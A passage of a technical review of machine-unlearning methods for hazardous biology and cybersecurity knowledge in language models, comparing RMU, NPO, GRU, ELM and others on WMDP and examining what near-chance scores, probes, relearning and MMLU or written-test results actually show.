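On the Llama models, RMU's lead over NPO on MMLU is 6.5 points in the random-perturbation paper, less than half the gap that Fan, Wang and colleagues found. RMU forgot less in the random-perturbation paper's runs, which could account for part of that lead. NPO's retain weights were also much smaller on Llama-3-8B (5 for biology and 10 for cybersecurity) than on Zephyr-7B. The search picked these weights as the best balance, so larger ones presumably weakened unlearning too much. NPO therefore seems harder to tune on Llama than on Zephyr or Mistral, and better tuning narrows its disadvantage without removing it.

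In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison with ELM, RMU's MMLU score on Mistral-7B fell to 27.1 with settings from a search on a Llama model. The random-perturbation paper later got 58.2 with RMU's standard Zephyr settings, a more natural choice because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. RMU's low score in the earlier comparison, and therefore ELM's large lead on Mistral, came from the settings.

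### How sensitive the methods are

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* includes a side experiment that shows how easily a training choice can weaken a baseline. It added dropout, a common training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, at layer 7. NPO with the MSE retain loss then almost stopped unlearning, with average WMDP accuracy rising from 26.2% to 51.9%, close to the original model's 54.4%. The same dropout barely affected RMU or NPO with the KL loss.

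The second experiment used a different benchmark, MUSE News, which tests whether a Llama-2-7B model trained on BBC articles can be made to forget some of them. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.2 on knowledge of both the articles to forget and the articles to keep. The table shows both scores after RMU with different values of c, the length of the target vector.

| c | Knowledge of forget articles | Knowledge of articles to keep |
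|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| 120 | 64.1 | 55.8 |
| 130 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| 140 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| 150 | 13.7 | 18.0 |

RMU did nothing useful at c = 120 and badly damaged the model at c = 150. Between those values, knowledge of the forget and retain articles fell together, so no value in the table removed one and kept the other. NPO with the KL loss failed at all seven pairs of forget and retain weights, with scores on the forget articles between 58 and 61. A paper that tried only one setting for each method could therefore report almost any result for RMU, but would report a bad one for NPO.

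These results don't carry over directly to WMDP, where the forget and retain texts are much less alike. But they show that RMU's stability on Zephyr-7B depends partly on having good settings available. Without them, a small change in settings can take the method from having no effect to damaging the model.

### Does GRU improve on its baselines?

GRU (Gradient Rectified Unlearning) works on the gradients instead of the loss. At each step it computes two of them, g_u from the forget loss and g_r from the prediction loss on the retain texts. If following g_u would raise the retain loss, GRU removes the part of g_u that points that way:

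$$\tilde{g}_u = g_u + \frac{\max\big(-\langle g_u, g_r\rangle,\; 0\big)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\; g_r$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is negative when the two gradients conflict. Suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_u is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so GRU adds 0.6 times g_r to g_u and gets (0, 0.8). This update is shorter than g_u and at right angles to g_r, so a very small step along it does not change the retain loss. If the gradients do not conflict, GRU uses g_u unchanged. Earlier work on multi-task training uses the same idea, as does OrthoGrad, which Diamant and colleagues tested.

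Wang and colleagues also average g_r over recent steps, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate, and they limit the length of the final gradient. On WMDP they gave the current batch 99% of the weight, so they did almost no averaging.

The GRU paper proves that, under certain conditions on the shape of the loss, a GRU step never leaves the retain loss higher than an ordinary unlearning step would. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step need not be at right angles to the retain gradient g_r. The guarantee also covers only the retain texts, and MMLU tests much more.

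The table shows the WMDP results on Zephyr-7B as percentages. GradDiff is the method Wang and colleagues call GD, and weighted gradient ascent is a variant that changes how much each forget token counts.

| Method | Biology, without → with GRU | Cybersecurity, without → with GRU | MMLU, without → with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 24.3 → 24.5 | 24.7 → 28.5 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.8 → 24.7 | 26.5 → 25.9 | 24.5 → 26.0 |
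| GradDiff | 24.7 → 24.7 | 24.4 → 25.1 | 25.9 → 30.0 |
| NPO | 26.6 → 25.6 | 27.9 → 27.9 | 30.3 → 37.0 |
| NPO + prediction loss | 27.1 → 26.4 | 34.9 → 35.2 | 47.2 → 50.3 |
| RMU, α = 100 | 26 → 26 | 31 → 28 | 41 → 44 |

GRU raised MMLU accuracy in every row, by 1.5 to 6.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even the smaller gains are probably more than sampling error. The gains in forgetting are less certain. Biology accuracy never fell by more than a point, which is well within sampling error, and cybersecurity accuracy rose slightly in three rows. The RMU scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the three-point drop in cybersecurity accuracy could be as small as two.

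Most of these gains are on broken models. In the first three rows, MMLU accuracy is at or near the level of random guessing with or without GRU, so a four-point improvement doesn't make these models usable. Five of those six models have exactly the same biology score, 24.74%, which suggests that they give the same letter to every biology question.

Tuning the baselines better improves results more than adding GRU does. NPO with GRU and a retain loss reached 50.3 on MMLU. In the random-perturbation paper, NPO with the KL loss and a weight chosen by search reached 55.8 without GRU, and it also removed more cybersecurity knowledge. RMU with GRU scored 44 on MMLU, 13 points below RMU at its published settings. Adding GRU to RMU with the retain weight α at 1,200 would be a much more informative test, because a strong retain loss may leave few gradient conflicts for GRU to remove.

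Wang and colleagues also tuned GRU more thoroughly than RMU. They searched 12 values of GRU's averaging parameter and seven of its length limit, but tested RMU at only one α, which its inventors had not recommended.

The evidence for GRU is better on TOFU. Wang and colleagues matched the models' general ability by blending weights, as Wang, Han and colleagues did, and found that GRU increased forgetting for both gradient ascent and NPO at all three levels they tried (85%, 90% and 95%). They also showed that limiting the gradient's length does not explain the gain, because that step alone did not improve gradient ascent. But all the blended models stayed far from TOFU's threshold for meaningful forgetting, and there is no equivalent test on WMDP. A blended comparison with RMU would show whether GRU improves the trade-off between forgetting and general ability or only reaches a different point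 on the same trade-off.

### SimNPO, Adaptive RMU and DPO

The random-perturbation paper also reran three methods whose reported results on WMDP had come largely from one group.

Fan, Liu and colleagues found SimNPO four points ahead of NPO on MMLU, but that lead disappeared in the new run. SimNPO and NPO score 55.9 and 55.8 with the KL retain loss, and 55.9 and 56.2 with MSE. Their WMDP averages are within a point of each other. On Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues found SimNPO 12 points behind NPO on MMLU, though it had also forgotten more. SimNPO may still help when the retain loss is weak, as it was in the original comparison, because its own loss then has to do more to limit the damage.

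Adaptive RMU's advantage at layer 7 also vanished, even though the same first author led both papers. Its five-point lead in biology from 2024 became a small deficit in the later paper, where it scored 29.4% and ordinary RMU scored 28.0% (lower is better), with nearly equal MMLU scores. The main known difference is β, which sets the length of the target relative to the original activation and was 5 in the first paper and 3 in the second. This supports the suspicion that the original gain came from stronger unlearning along the same trade-off with general ability. It doesn't affect the more useful claim that Adaptive RMU works in later layers without a new search for c.

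DPO forgot more in the random-perturbation paper than Fan, Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice results for refusal methods suggested. With the KL loss, it reached 29.1% on biology and 25.1% on cybersecurity, about as low as NPO, and kept 53.7 on MMLU. Fan, Wang and colleagues used generated question-and-answer pairs as training data, while the other team drew on a list of 100 stock refusals. Either the data or the stronger retain loss could explain the difference.

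### Where each claim stands

The table sorts the main WMDP claims by what happened when somebody else, or the same group with a new recipe, ran the method.

| Claim | Later result | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearns Zephyr-7B at a cost of one or two MMLU points | Several teams got nearly the same scores | Confirmed, at the published settings |
| TAR makes unlearning last | Che and colleagues could restore biology accuracy only to 36% | Confirmed, with a severe loss of fluency |
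| ELM writes more fluently than RMU | Che and colleagues found the same on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Confirmed, by a team that included ELM's lead author |
| ELM forgets far more than RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32% against 46%) | 24% against 26% in Che and colleagues' run | Contradicted, as RMU had been poorly tuned |
| LLMU barely unlearns biology | Tamirisa and colleagues got 30% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Contradicted |
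| NPO loses far more general ability than RMU | Nearly level on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, still behind on Llama | Partly contradicted |
| SimNPO keeps more general ability than NPO | No difference on Zephyr-7B, worse on Llama-3-8B | Contradicted |
| Adaptive RMU forgets more than RMU at layer 7 | No difference at a smaller β | Contradicted, by an overlapping team |
| RMU+LAT is more durable than RMU | Fan, Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain | Contradicted |
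| GRU improves RMU and NPO | No rerun in either large comparison | Unchecked |
| DUET matches RMU on forgetting and keeps more MMLU accuracy | No rerun in either large comparison | Unchecked |
| Tang and Khanna's contrastive loss improves every method they added it to | No rerun in either large comparison | Unchecked |

Most of the contradicted claims depended on a baseline that did badly, and in each of those cases the baseline improved when another team tuned it better. The claims about RMU on Zephyr-7B and TAR's durability instead concerned large effects that did not depend on how well a rival method performed.

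Of the claims that other teams haven't checked, DUET's is the most promising because its RMU baseline on Zephyr-7B scored about the same as in other teams' tests, though doubts about DUET's margins remain. GRU's WMDP claim is weaker because its baselines scored far below the best published versions of the same methods. Tang and Khanna's consistent gains are encouraging, but they chose and tuned all the baselines themselves.

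## What does a score near 25% mean?

Unlearning papers treat 25% as the target for forget accuracy because a model that guesses on a four-choice test gets about a quarter of the questions right. But a model that scores 25% may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or it may still have that knowledge and be unable to answer any question sensibly. The score is also less precise than the decimals in most tables suggest.

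### How precise is a WMDP score?

A guesser does not score exactly 25% on every attempt. The standard error measures how far a guesser's score typically strays from 25% on a test of n questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

The standard error of a random guesser's score is 1.2 points on the 1,273 biology questions and 1.0 point on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. About 95% of guessers would score within two standard errors of 25%, which is between 22.6 and 27.4 in biology and 23.1 and 26.9 in cybersecurity. RMU's published scores on Zephyr-7B are 31.2 in biology and 28.2 in cybersecurity, about five and three standard errors above 25%, so the unlearned model still does better than guessing.

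The gap between two methods' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores can be off. If two models guess independently, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points in biology and 1.4 in cybersecurity. A one-point lead is therefore within the noise, and a biology lead of less than about 3.4 points could be chance. Comparing the models' answers question by question can give a more precise estimate. If only 10% of the biology questions had one model right and the other wrong, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. That calculation requires each model's individual answers, which a table of accuracies doesn't include.

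Reporting only the best of several results also biases the score downward. Suppose a team saves eight versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 28% on biology questions, and reports the lowest score. If the errors in the eight scores were independent, the reported score would be about 1.8 points too low on average. The real bias is smaller because the versions share most of their weights and are tested on the same questions. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs.

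Converting accuracy into the number of questions a model knows makes the scores easier to interpret. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k). Solving for k gives these estimates for Zephyr-7B:

| Field | Accuracy, original | Accuracy after RMU | Questions known, original | Questions known after RMU | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
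| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 657 | 105 | 84% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 503 | 85 | 83% |

The two shares are similar, but the cybersecurity share is less certain because Zephyr-7B starts only 19 points above guessing on those questions. Within two standard errors of the score after unlearning, RMU removed 77% to 91% of the biology margin and 73% to 94% of the cybersecurity margin. These estimates are also crude, because a model can know enough to rule out two options and then guess between the other two.

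### What should an ignorant model score?

The 25% target is right only if a model without hazardous knowledge would have to guess on every question. If some questions are harmless, a well-targeted method should leave the model able to answer them, so its score should stay above 25%. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, sampled 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Their examples concern everyday commands that computing students learn early.

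They worked out a floor for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. If the model guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the other 20, it would score:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest, so the true floor is probably higher. If Gemma answered all 20 correctly, the floor would be 37%.

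The upper figure, 37%, is also the score of Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, which trains a model's middle layers to represent hazardous requests as if they were harmless. LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy by 21.2 points, and RMU lowered it by 24.0, to about 34%. RMU is closer to the target if the floor is 25% or 30%, and LIRA is closer if it is 37%. Ideally, researchers would choose a floor before seeing their method's score.

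The estimate rests on one team's judgement of a small sample. Finding 20 harmless questions in 128 is compatible with a true share of about 10% to 23%. Li and colleagues' published breakdown gives the estimate some support. They classed 271 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions (14%) as background knowledge, though they did not call those questions harmless.

The same calculation gives a floor of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%. RMU's cybersecurity score of 28.2% is almost exactly at that floor. This would be ideal if its correct answers were concentrated on the harmless questions, but the total doesn't show which questions it got right. RMU also does badly on MMLU's introductory computer security questions, so it probably removed some harmless knowledge and kept some hazardous knowledge.

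Test-takers can also answer some multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. The right option may be the longest, for example, or the only one that fits the wording of the question. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B could answer well over 63% of the multiple-choice questions before it had learned anything about those authors. They removed the questions that could be answered without that knowledge.

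*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addresses such shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions with two subsets. One contains multiple-choice questions meant to resist shortcuts. The other contains questions converted to a cloze format, in which the model doesn't see the options side by side and so can't compare them for clues.

If one biology question in twelve could be answered from clues in the question or its options, a model that knew no hazardous biology but used those clues and guessed on the rest would score 31.2%, which is RMU's score on Zephyr-7B. A model that scores 25% on such a test may therefore be doing worse than a novice, because it has also stopped using clues the novice would notice. RMU could plausibly have this effect, since it scrambles the activations on the options as well as the question.

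The score of a model that never learned the material would be a better reference point than 25%. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered documents containing hazardous biology terms. A filtered model's score estimates what a model without the hazardous knowledge gets on the test, including any correct answers it gets through shortcuts. But the estimate doesn't carry over directly to other models. Their unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the biology questions, and a more capable model would probably be better at working out answers it did not know. Their stronger filter also removed 8% to 9% of all documents, so the filtered model lacks other knowledge besides that related to weapons.

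### Four causes of a chance score

A model can score near 25% for at least four reasons. The unlearning method may have removed the knowledge from the weights. It may instead have left the knowledge there but stopped the model from using it to answer hazardous questions. The model may refuse to answer. Or it may be so damaged that it picks the same letter for every question.

The table lists the results each cause should produce on other tests. These expectations follow from the definitions, and a real model may show a mixture.

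| Cause | Letters the model picks | Written answers to hazardous questions | Effect of a little further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Spread over all four | Fluent, but wrong or uncertain | Accuracy rises slowly |
| Blocked access | Spread over all four | Wrong, off-topic or garbled | Accuracy returns quickly |
| Refusal | Often still correct | Polite refusals | Accuracy returns quickly |
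| Broken model | Often the same letter | Garbled, as on other subjects | Varies |

Refusal is the least likely explanation for a low score under the usual scoring, because refusal training can leave the model's ranking of the four answer letters unchanged. Refusal matters more in versions of the test that ask for a written answer, where it counts as wrong.

The simplest way to detect a broken model is to count how often it picks each letter. A model that always picks the same letter scores exactly the share of questions for which that letter is correct, which probably explains why several damaged models had identical scores in the GRU paper. A team can test whether a model is doing this by shuffling the options, since a model with some knowledge will follow the right answer to its new position instead of repeating the same letter.

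### What the logits show

A model can be broken without always choosing the same letter. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared the logits that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the four answer letters on WMDP questions with those of its four highest-ranked tokens, both before and after unlearning.

After NPO, all four letters had similarly low logits, far below those of the highest-ranked tokens, which led to malformed text. The standard scorer compares only the four letters and takes whichever is slightly ahead, so NPO's 28% accuracy is based on letters the model would not have written if left to answer freely. RMU's logits stayed closer to the original model's, but the order of the four letters changed. The RMU model still treated the prompt as a multiple-choice question and picked a wrong option.

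Fan, Wang and colleagues also print the models' answers to one question. The original model chose the right letter. The NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong letter, so they would score the same on this question. In free text, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote a phrase of ordinary words unrelated to the question.

These results suggest that NPO had broken the model's ability to respond to such prompts, while RMU had disrupted its handling of the content. However, they come from only one NPO model, which had lost 18 points on MMLU. The NPO run in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* kept nearly all of Zephyr-7B's general ability and might give quite different results. Any team could check its own model by reporting how often one of the four answer letters is the highest-ranked token in the whole vocabulary. If that share is low,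 forget accuracy is weak evidence of what the model knows.

### Free-text answers

The entailment score tests what a model writes. Fan, Wang and colleagues show the model two examples of short answers before each question so that it doesn't lose marks over format. Their main judge is a model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a 95% interval and the score when GPT-4o-mini is the judge.

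| Method | Entailment score | 95% interval | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.25 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.17 |
| RR | 0.18 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01 |
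| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, TAR | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 | 0.00 |

The choice of judge makes little difference. GPT-4o-mini is stricter with the original model and with ELM, but the broad order of the methods stays the same, and a larger version of the first judge gives scores within 0.02 of the first judge's. The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

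NPO and RMU had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%, but their entailment scores were 0.02 and 0.16. This gap doesn't show that NPO removed more knowledge, because all four causes lower the entailment score, and a model that writes gibberish gets zero even if its weights still contain the knowledge. Che and colleagues found that models treated with GradDiff and TAR, which are among the methods at the bottom of the table, could barely hold a conversation.

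A fluent model that knows nothing should probably score well above zero. In the printed example, the original model's free-text answer begins with an option letter, which suggests that the model could see the four options. Its entailment score of 0.70 also matches its multiple-choice accuracy of about 70%, and models usually do worse without options. If the options were visible, a model that copied one out at random would be right about a quarter of the time. In that case, DPO's 0.24 is about what guessing would give, ELM's 0.38 is clearly better, and RMU's 0.16 is worse, presumably because some of its replies aren't answers.

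ELM's score is the most surprising, because its inventors designed it to make a model behave like a novice. Che and colleagues' best ELM model scored 24% on the multiple-choice questions, the lowest of the eight methods they tested. Fan, Wang and colleagues trained their own ELM model with similar settings and found that the refusal family, in which they include ELM, was the least effective on multiple choice. Their ELM model may therefore have forgotten less than Che and colleagues' model. It also had almost no resistance to prompts written to bring the knowledge back, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

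On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the two measures rank NPO and RMU in opposite orders. RMU had lower multiple-choice accuracy than NPO (32% against 36%) but a higher entailment score (0.34 against 0.28). NPO's entailment score was also far higher than the 0.02 it got on Llama, so a method's score on one model may not predict its score on another.

Easley and Farquhar found an even sharper split on Gemma 2 9B when they measured the prediction loss on correct answers to questions about the hazardous material, rather than judging free-text answers. GradDiff raised that loss by 35.5, which made the model extremely unlikely to write the correct answers, but it lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 1.1 points. Someone looking only at multiple-choice accuracy would conclude that GradDiff had removed almost nothing. RMU raised the loss by 1.7 and lowered accuracy by 24.0 points.

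### What linear probes can and cannot rule out

Linear probes help test whether a model still processes the right answer internally without expressing it. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the questions, and on the other half the probes did only slightly better than guessing, in both fields and at both model sizes. From this, they concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

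A probe can find nothing even if the knowledge is still in the model's weights, because it reads activations. RMU leaves the weights of most layers unchanged. If layer 20 of Zephyr-7B helped to answer a virology question before unlearning, it still has the weights to do so, but it no longer receives activations it can use. The probe result makes refusal an unlikely explanation for RMU's scores, but it can't distinguish lost knowledge from blocked access.

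The probes could also have missed something. Half of the biology test is about 640 questions, a small training set for a classifier whose input has thousands of entries. A linear classifier also can't detect information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

### What relearning implies

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can distinguish lost knowledge from blocked access better than a probe can. A model that has lost the knowledge has to relearn it from the new training text, at about the pace of a model that never had it, while a little training may restore access to knowledge that is still there.

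*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from earlier work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues. An RMU model that scored 29.9% on the biology questions reached 62.4% after a very small amount of further training, close to the original model's 64.4%. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean the model could answer about 80 questions before the further training and about 635 after it. So little training text could hardly have taught it about 550 answers, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

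O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, so the models never learned the hazardous knowledge. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology texts, whereas other teams have usually been able to undo unlearning within a few hundred steps. Lee and colleagues saw the same contrast in tiny bilingual models.

A model that scores near 25% and relearns hazardous knowledge slowly can still be unsafe in some settings. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Even when a score near 25% reflects real ignorance, it measures only what the model can do without help.

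### Can the tests themselves mislead?

Feng and colleagues argue that evaluations can understate or overstate unlearning. An evaluation understates it if the model learns something from the test and the evaluator mistakes this for leftover knowledge, and overstates it if the model can still show the knowledge in a format that wasn't tested.

Their first evidence that fine-tuning a model to test its knowledge can also teach it comes from TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. The model had presumably learned what right answers tend to look like. Someone who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake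 it for recovered knowledge.

Prompts can carry information too. Researchers often test unlearned models with long, computer-optimised prompts meant to bring out hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues calculate that a typical one can hold about 1,500 bits. In one published test, such a prompt raised an unlearned model's biology accuracy to nearly 55%. Stating the correct letter for that many questions would take about 1,430 bits, at two bits per question, so the prompt could in principle have contained those answers.

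A prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, so Feng and colleagues tested whether an optimised prompt could carry them. They optimised a prompt on a copy of a small model that had memorised the WMDP biology questions, then gave the prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can raise the score of a model that was never unlearned, but not that the same thing happened in earlier tests, where no copy of the model had memorised the answers. Some of the gain may also have come from the prompt helping the small model answer in the expected form.

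The results on format are stronger. Feng and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the probability of each letter and by the average probability of each option's text. After further fine-tuning, unlearned models recovered most of their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the difference was largest for NPO. In a similar comparison, an unlearned model given an optimised prompt scored 53.9% by letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

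They also measured how much prompting Zephyr-7B needed to produce the right answer before and after unlearning, on 100 questions from each of the three WMDP fields. The conclusion depended on what counted as success:

| What counts as a correct answer | Effect of unlearning on success |
|---|---|
| The right letter beats the other three | RMU and NPO both lower it slightly |
| The right letter beats every other token | RMU and NPO both lower it a lot |
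| The model writes out the right answer | RMU lowers it in biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tends to raise it |

The gap between the first two rows fits Fan, Wang and colleagues' finding about NPO's logits, because an answer letter can have a higher logit than the other three and still rank far below the tokens the model would write. NPO's result in the last row is harder to explain and conflicts with its entailment score of 0.02 on Llama. The experiment covers two unlearning methods and a small sample of questions, and Feng and colleagues present their findings as proof that the flaws exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

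The knowledge also came back with fewer examples when the text used for further training had the same form as the text used during unlearning, such as multiple-choice questions or scientific papers. An evaluator who trains on a different form may therefore overestimate how durable the unlearning was.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit how much information a test can add and report that limit. They also recommend scoring unlearned models in several formats and reporting all the results together. As a demanding extra check, they recommend testing for memorisation. Unlearning has failed if a model can still reproduce a passage from a very short prompt, but the test is inconclusive if it can't.

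Some tests can teach a model the material they are meant to detect, and a control model would correct for much of this problem. An evaluator could give the same prompts or further training to a model that never learned the material, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and subtract that model's gain from the unlearned model's. The remainder would better estimate how much knowledge the unlearned model had kept, provided that the two models were similar in size and general ability.

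## What ability is lost when MMLU hardly moves?

Many unlearning papers use average MMLU accuracy as their main evidence that a model has kept its general ability. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), for example, uses it as the measure of retention on WMDP. But the average covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose one of them completely while the average barely changes. MMLU also tests only which answer letter the model ranks highest, so it doesn't measure the model's ability to write.

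### Subjects close to the forget set

Li and colleagues scored their models separately on the four MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned fields. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after RMU.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
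| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B do no better than guessing in virology, and Yi-34B loses 38 points in computer security. Scores in college biology and college computer science fall much less, and some of those changes are probably due to chance. For example, Zephyr-7B's one-point drop in college computer science is a difference of one question.

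These losses hardly affect the average because the subjects are small. Of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, 166 are on virology and 100 are on computer security. Zephyr-7B answered about 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions correctly, which together lower its overall score by less than half a point. The two subjects make up about 2% of the test but account for almost half of the model's total drop in score.

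RMU also lost more accuracy in these two subjects than the methods it beat on average MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD lost 12 to 15 points in virology and 3 to 13 in computer security, while RMU lost 26.5 and 20. Part of the difference is explained by RMU removing more WMDP knowledge. The other methods' losses were spread across more subjects. SSD, for example, lost 21.6 points in college biology, where RMU lost 4.9.

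A limit on average loss does little to protect individual subjects. If Zephyr-7B fell to guessing in one subject of average size and difficulty, its overall score would drop by about 0.6 points. Qian and colleagues allowed a 10% loss on MMLU, which would be 5.8 points for Zephyr-7B, so the model could fall to guessing in about ten such subjects and stay within the limit.

### Is the loss in virology damage or the aim?

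A developer would expect some loss in virology, because more than half of WMDP's biology questions concern viruses or closely related work. They include 228 on dual-use virology, 228 on viral vectors and 233 on enhanced pathogens. A provider worried about biological weapons might accept a model that knows little about viruses.

Li and colleagues want to remove expert-level virology and keep general biology, and they count MMLU's virology questions as introductory. They conclude that RMU "unlearns too much".

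Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions was 27.4 points above guessing. RMU removed 97% of that margin, compared with 84% of the margin on WMDP's biology questions. A method that distinguished introductory from hazardous knowledge should remove more of the WMDP margin. With only 166 virology questions, the true share removed could be as low as about 70%, but even that would be a large loss of knowledge the method was supposed to spare. RMU was more selective on Mixtral, where it removed 63% of the virology margin and 82% of the WMDP biology margin.

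MMLU's virology questions are an imperfect measure of lost ability. GPT-4 got only 58.2% of them right, compared with 83.4% on MMLU as a whole, so some are probably ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Some may also overlap with what WMDP tests. Biosecurity experts could largely determine whether the lost knowledge is hazardous by sorting the 166 questions by hazard and checking which ones the unlearned model gets wrong.

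It also matters who loses the knowledge. Giving approved users the original model would not help a nursing student with a basic question about viruses, who has no reason to apply for access. The loss of computer security knowledge is harder to defend, because the basics mostly help people protect themselves.

### Tests that require writing

An unlearned model can keep its MMLU score and still be unable to write a usable answer. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning biology with NPO and with RMU. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MathQA, and two that require written answers, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

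| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Written | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | Written | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The NPO model is four points behind on MMLU and two behind on MathQA, but it solves no GSM8K problems. It probably has not forgotten arithmetic, since it picks the right option on about half of the MathQA problems. More likely, its written replies break down before they reach an answer. NPO models also give garbled answers to WMDP questions, which a developer might mistake for successful forgetting. On GSM8K the failure is plainly damage, because arithmetic has nothing to do with the biology texts.

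This damage shows up in writing because errors accumulate. A worked solution may need 150 tokens, each of which depends on those before it. If the model had a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, it would finish only about 5% of such solutions intact. The same error rate would be hard to notice on multiple-choice questions, where the answer depends on a single position.

Fan, Wang and colleagues don't report the original Qwen model's scores, so RMU's 0.45 on IFEval could be a large loss or no loss. NPO and RMU can still be compared without those scores, but only on one model, with one training run per method. NPO's results also vary a lot with the retain loss, so a better-tuned version might write normally.

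The results for all twelve methods on the written tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct appear only in a chart. Output-based methods such as NPO generally lost much more on the written tests than on the multiple-choice ones. Since DPO's advantage also appears only on the written tests, a reader who saw only MMLU would underrate DPO and overrate NPO. The chart combines the two written tests, IFEval and GSM8K, with a harmonic mean, so a method that scored zero on GSM8K would get a combined score of zero even if it did well on IFEval.

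Perplexity on ordinary text is a check that takes less compute. It measures how badly a model predicts a passage, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) measured it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, after unlearning WMDP with RMU and LLMU.

| Model | Original | After RMU | After LLMU |
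|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7.90 | 8.49 | 30,300 |
| Llama | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.7 |

Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so after LLMU the model predicts web pages about as badly as if it were choosing tokens at random. When LLMU was used to unlearn a separate biology dataset, Zephyr's perplexity reached about two billion, far worse than random choice. A few extremely bad predictions can push perplexity this high, so these figures don't prove that every sentence the model writes is gibberish, but no one could use such a model with confidence.

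Low perplexity is less informative. LLMU only doubled Llama's perplexity, but MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and the MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.07 to 5.17. Unlearning methods usually train on general text to preserve ability, so perplexity on similar text may be the last measure to get worse.

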